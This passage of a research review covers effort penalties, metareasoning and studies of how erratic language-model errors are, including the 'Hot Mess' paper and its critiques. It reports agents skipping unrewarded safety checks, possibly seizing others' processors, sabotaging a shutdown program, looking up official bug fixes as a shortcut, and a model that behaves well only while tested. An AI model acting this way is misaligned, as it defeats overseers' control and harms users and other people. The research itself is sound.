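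An agent that saves effort may cut back on work that users care about. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives examples such as how often the agent retries, how much of its memory it consults and whether it asks the user. Teams of agents can have the same problem. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 1982 result by the economist Bengt Holmström. He showed that when a team divides everything it produces among its members and nobody can observe individual effort, there is generally no way to divide it that leads them all to work as hard as they should.

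This theory applies to a language model only insofar as training rewards act like payment. Those rewards usually cover only part of what users want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose objective includes only some of the features a person cares about, when all of those features compete for limited resources. It proves that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could still take resources from an omitted feature and use them to increase one in its objective.

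Suppose an agent uses 40 tokens to confirm that a folder has a backup before deleting it, and training subtracts 0.005 points per token. The check lowers the agent's reward by 0.2. In one task out of 100, it saves the user from a loss worth 50 points, an average benefit of 0.5 per task. If the training reward doesn't account for lost files, it includes the 0.2 penalty but not the 0.5 benefit, so training discourages a check that users would want. With no penalty on tokens, the reward would be the same with or without the check, so training would not discourage it.

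Solving the regress would not help here, because an agent that could work out exactly how much thought would maximize its reward would skip the check every time. Designers could reward the check directly. They could also revise the objective as they notice what it leaves out, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed can work in principle. Rewarding longer reasoning would be a poor solution because, as Sreenivas and Larson note, an agent rewarded for each token has an incentive to overthink simple problems.

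### Why an agent might seek more computation

Thinking is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals could all benefit from more computation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites 2021 work by Turner and colleagues and by Carlsmith on the possibility that advanced AI systems will seek and accumulate power. Control over computation would be one form of power.

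Sreenivas and Larson's formula implies a simple version of this incentive, although they don't discuss it. As the cost of thinking falls, the agent's best possible payoff rises. In Horvitz and Breese's example, halving the cost from 0.04 to 0.02 raised the payoff from 0.23 to 0.48. An agent that maximized this payoff would sacrifice up to a quarter of the value of a complete answer to halve that cost. It might lower the cost by finding a faster algorithm, which its user would probably welcome, or by taking over processors that other people need.

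This incentive has limits. Even free computation can't be worth more to the agent than perfect information, which is worth little in a small task but could be worth a lot in an open-ended one, such as a long research project. The incentive is also a problem only if the agent can obtain more computation and its objective leaves out some of the harm this does to others. If the objective included all of that harm, the agent would take extra processors only when doing so was worthwhile overall.

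The regress could strengthen the incentive, because an agent determined to verify its own methods at every level would always have a use for more computation. This need would be limited if the agent weighed whether each level was worth the computation it required.

An agent penalized for thinking can still want more computation. It might skip a check that doesn't affect its reward, then use the saved computation, and any more it can get, for work that does.

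### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one feature of an agent or its training and keep the rest the same.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The regress | Add more levels of review to the decision to stop | The agent's action keeps changing from level to level |
| Thought cut short | Allow more time or tokens | Repeated runs agree more often, and the action moves closer to what the designers intended |
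| Training that nobody can read | Impose a known stopping rule and allow plenty of tokens | The unexpected behavior continues |
| Unrewarded checks | Keep the penalty on tokens but reward the checks | The agent starts making the checks again |
| Seeking computation | Offer extra processors on tasks where more thought helps and on tasks where it doesn't | The agent takes them mainly where more thought helps |

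The test for the regress needs another control, because a language model can give different answers when it reviews the same decision twice at the same level. If its action changes as often between two such reviews as between one level and the next, the variation comes from the model's inconsistency, not from the regress.

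## What experiments show about long reasoning and erratic behaviour

If long thinking makes an agent erratic, repeated runs of the same task should disagree more when the agent thinks for longer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern by running several language models at least 30 times on each question. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

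### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can be wrong in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Statisticians separate the two with bias, the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance, the spread of its answers around their own average. If error is the average squared distance from the correct answer, then

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

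error-incoherence = variance / error.

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake on every run, and 1 if its average answer is right and all of its error comes from variation between runs. Suppose three programs estimate how many hours a job will take, and the correct answer is 100.

| Program | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
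| B | 98 or 114, equally often | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| C | 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

All three programs have the same error, but they need different repairs. A user could correct program A by subtracting 10 from its answer, and program C by averaging many runs.

For software, Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test, an automatic check of one part of a program, as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the test's error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. For a group of equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that the model would pass a randomly chosen failed test on another run, so a high value means that the model can often pass the tests it failed.

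### Models, questions and runs

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all in use in the summer of 2025. They answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions on topics such as being disconnected. They also worked on 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

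For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers put ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt and ran each version three times. They ran the whole set of software tasks 30 times, allowing up to 250 messages and an hour per task. In a separate check with 100 answers per science question, the overall estimates of bias and variance stabilised at about 30 answers per question.

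Multiple-choice answers have no natural distance between them, so Hägele and colleagues asked the Claude and OpenAI models for the probability that each option was correct. They used a logarithmic measure of error that, like squared error, splits into bias and variance. Both measures gave the same overall pattern.

They also built a task in which they controlled the goal completely. They trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, basing each step on its own previous one.

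### Longer runs had less consistent errors

In all of these settings, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more steps. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. But a hard question could cause both long reasoning and inconsistent answers, so they also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs on each science question at the median number of reasoning tokens, and the runs on each software task at the median number of actions. The longer runs were almost as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

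Accuracy can stay the same while incoherence rises, because a model can make the same number of errors less consistently. Suppose that in short runs a model always gets the same five questions right and another five wrong, but in long runs it gets each of the ten right half the time. Its accuracy is 50 percent in both cases, but you could predict which questions it will get wrong only in the short runs.

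Results on the safety questions followed the same pattern but were noisier. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every run, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

### Larger budgets had the opposite effect

Hägele and colleagues also varied how much the models could reason, using the low, medium and high settings for the OpenAI models and budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On the science questions, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs.

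These results are compatible, since a run may be long because it has gone badly. This is also why Gema and colleagues' sorted responses were weaker evidence than their assigned budgets.

Suppose 80 percent of a model's runs go smoothly, take 1,000 tokens and reach its usual answer 95 percent of the time. The other 20 percent run into trouble, take 5,000 tokens and reach the usual answer half the time. A larger budget lets the troubled runs continue to 7,000 tokens, and 60 percent of them reach the usual answer. The share of all runs that reach the usual answer rises from 86 to 88 percent, but the long runs are still much less consistent than the short ones. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help by giving models more chances to go back and correct errors, but they didn't establish the mechanism.

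Combining several runs had a stronger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If program B in the table averaged four runs, its variance would fall from 64 to 16 and its error-incoherence from 0.64 to 0.31. An agent can't always do this, because some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be averaged.

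### Length as a symptom

Reasoning length may also depend more on the question than on the model. Different models tended to reason longer on the same GPQA questions, but people's difficulty ratings did not clearly predict how long the models would reason. The questions that drew longer reasoning seem to be hard for models in particular.

Comparing runs on the same question does not fully remove this problem. The forum post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a longer one can make more of them look plausible. Long runs would then end in more varied answers because of how the question is built, regardless of the model.

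To test whether longer reasoning itself causes inconsistency, researchers would have to set its length independently of how each run was going. The budget experiment comes closest to this, and its results mostly suggest that longer reasoning reduces inconsistency. It therefore seems more useful to treat an unusually long run as a warning than to prevent it. A developer could respond by running the task again or asking a person to check it, whereas cutting the run short might remove the reasoning that would have fixed the problem.

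### Are larger models more erratic?

Hägele and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones. Google's larger Gemma 3 models were also more incoherent on the hardest questions, but Meta's larger Llama 3 models were not. In the bowl-shaped task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. The researchers concluded that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

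The forum user RobertM disputed much of this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM argued that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger, and that the small models in the bowl-shaped task failed from lack of ability, not because they had a different goal. RobertM accepted that the researchers could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with task length.

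RobertM mainly objected to the word "incoherence", because readers would take it to mean that a model can't pursue a goal. A model with a bias of one millionth and a variance of one thousandth has an error-incoherence of almost 1, but it hardly ever makes a mistake, and that figure doesn't show that it would be bad at pursuing a harmful goal.

One of the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The abstract of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", and a later version uses "error-incoherence". In a reply under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a member of the team apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team had revised, but defended the paper. They said that incoherence has a complex relationship with model size but an "extremely robust"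 one with reasoning length. AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error, but they don't try to control how much of it comes from bias and how much from variance.

They also disagreed about deception. RobertM objected that the paper practically assumes away a model that behaves well during tests and pursues its own goal later. The reply was that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but during the tests it would make few harmful errors, and those could be ordinary slips. A high error-incoherence would then give false reassurance.

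Another critic, in *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepted the finding about length but argued that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

### A measure that rises with accuracy

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a more technical problem with the logarithmic measure. When a model answers with a single letter, the measure takes the model's most common answer as its central one. If that answer is correct, the bias is almost zero and nearly all the remaining error counts as variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores 0.125.

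Error-incoherence based on squared error has a similar feature. For a unit test it equals the pass rate, so a test that passes in 90 percent of runs scores 0.9 and one that passes in 10 percent scores 0.1, even though the results vary equally in both.

For a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time on four questions and is right 70 percent of the time on the other six. It departs from its usual answer 18 times and is wrong 58 times, so it scores 0.31. The large model gives the same wrong answer every time on one question and is right 90 percent of the time on the other nine. It departs from its usual answer 9 times and is wrong 19 times, so it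 scores 0.47. The large model has higher error-incoherence even though it is more accurate and more consistent.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, and they also fell on the science questions. Larger models therefore contradict themselves less often, even where variance makes up a larger share of their remaining errors.

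This criticism applies less strongly to the finding about length, which Graham and colleagues did not re-examine. Models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning, yet the score rose, even though lower accuracy tends to reduce it. In the comparison of runs on the same question, accuracy was nearly equal. Repeating that comparison with a simple rate of disagreement would help show whether the finding holds.

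### Tests on newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 questions on which a sensible agent should have a stable view, such as whether it is all right to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The chat models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question, where 1 means the model never changed position. Each model took the same position all 20 times on between 71 and 94 percent of the questions.

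These models contradict themselves much less than the phrase "hot mess" suggests, at least on clear questions. But the researchers turned extended reasoning off or set it to low, so the test can't show whether longer reasoning would have made the answers less consistent.

Training can make a model erratic. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had received extra training on narrow sets of examples. One version, trained to write insecure code, took an average of about 2.4 different positions per question. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Its score on grade-school mathematics also fell from 94 to 78 percent, but some other retrained versions became inconsistent without losing any skill. For two versions trained on politically slanted economics answers, adding an equal number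 of harmless examples to the training data restored the original consistency.

Two other tests of recent models show how much the kind of error depends on the task. In *AgentLens* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. So of the 17 scenarios it failed at least once, it also passed 16 at least once. The researchers had chosen a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so a stronger or weaker model might have been more consistent.

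*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on a visual task in which models follow paths through an image and list eight colors in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5 percent of the time for GPT-5.4 and 59.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random mistakes would almost never produce identical sequences. Both models have a consistent difficulty with the task, and averaging more runs would do little to remove it.

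### Following rules and resisting pressure

An agent can be consistent and still break rules or give in to manipulation. Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three versions, one neutral and two with an irrelevant addition, such as a threat or the offer of a tip. Each model answered each version 20 times. Every chat model kept the same position in all 60 answers to at least 17 of the questions. Most of the models had extended reasoning turned off, so they did not need it to resist this mild pressure. They might need it to resist stronger manipulation.

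More thinking did not always help in the effort comparisons described earlier. When other agents' reports were false, higher effort helped Claude Sonnet 5 but hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash. Longer reasoning had opposite effects on whether Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 accepted shutdown. It also led GPT-5.6 Sol to look up official bug fixes more often, so more thinking can help an agent find a shortcut.

Unclear instructions can also cause behavior that looks like disobedience. Graham and colleagues discuss an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which reasoning models were told to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown program and kept working. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the models largely stopped doing this when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models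 had been resolving a conflict between the two instructions.

### Training for short answers

From the folder example in the previous section, we would expect a penalty on tokens to make an agent drop checks that don't affect its reward. Anthropic's warning about skipped checks in Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is consistent with this. However, an effort setting differs from a penalty during training, and Anthropic gives no figures with the warning.

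The training experiments by De Sabbata and colleagues and by Kassenaar and colleagues are more relevant to the prediction because both rewarded shorter reasoning. Accuracy mostly held up, but the experiments used questions with known answers, where skipping a check matters only if the final answer is wrong. The results therefore provide little evidence about checks whose benefit isn't scored, such as confirming that a backup exists.

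A more direct experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with a penalty on tokens and one without. Researchers would then give both copies tasks where a safety check takes effort but doesn't affect the score, and count how often each copy does the check.

### The missing variable

Hägele and colleagues changed the reasoning budget, the model size and the number of runs they combined. Graham and colleagues changed the training data and the wording of questions. None of these studies varied the number of levels of metareasoning. That would mean having a model decide whether to stop, review that decision, then review the review, and recording whether its action changed at each level.

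The nearest measurement is Hägele and colleagues' count of how often the word "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 models' reasoning, relative to its length. They treated the word as a possible sign that a model was rechecking its work. More frequent use went with more incoherent errors on the general-knowledge questions, but showed no clear relationship on the science questions. A model that writes "Wait" is usually rechecking the problem, not working out how long to think.

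We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether the regress makes agents erratic. They provide more evidence about two of the other explanations. Larger budgets made repeated runs slightly more consistent for most models, which is consistent with some erratic behavior coming from reasoning being cut short. Narrow training made GPT-4.1 contradict itself, which supports the explanation based on training.

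Researchers testing the regress would need many runs at each level of review, because GLM-5.1 had mixed results on half of its coding scenarios when nothing changed between runs.
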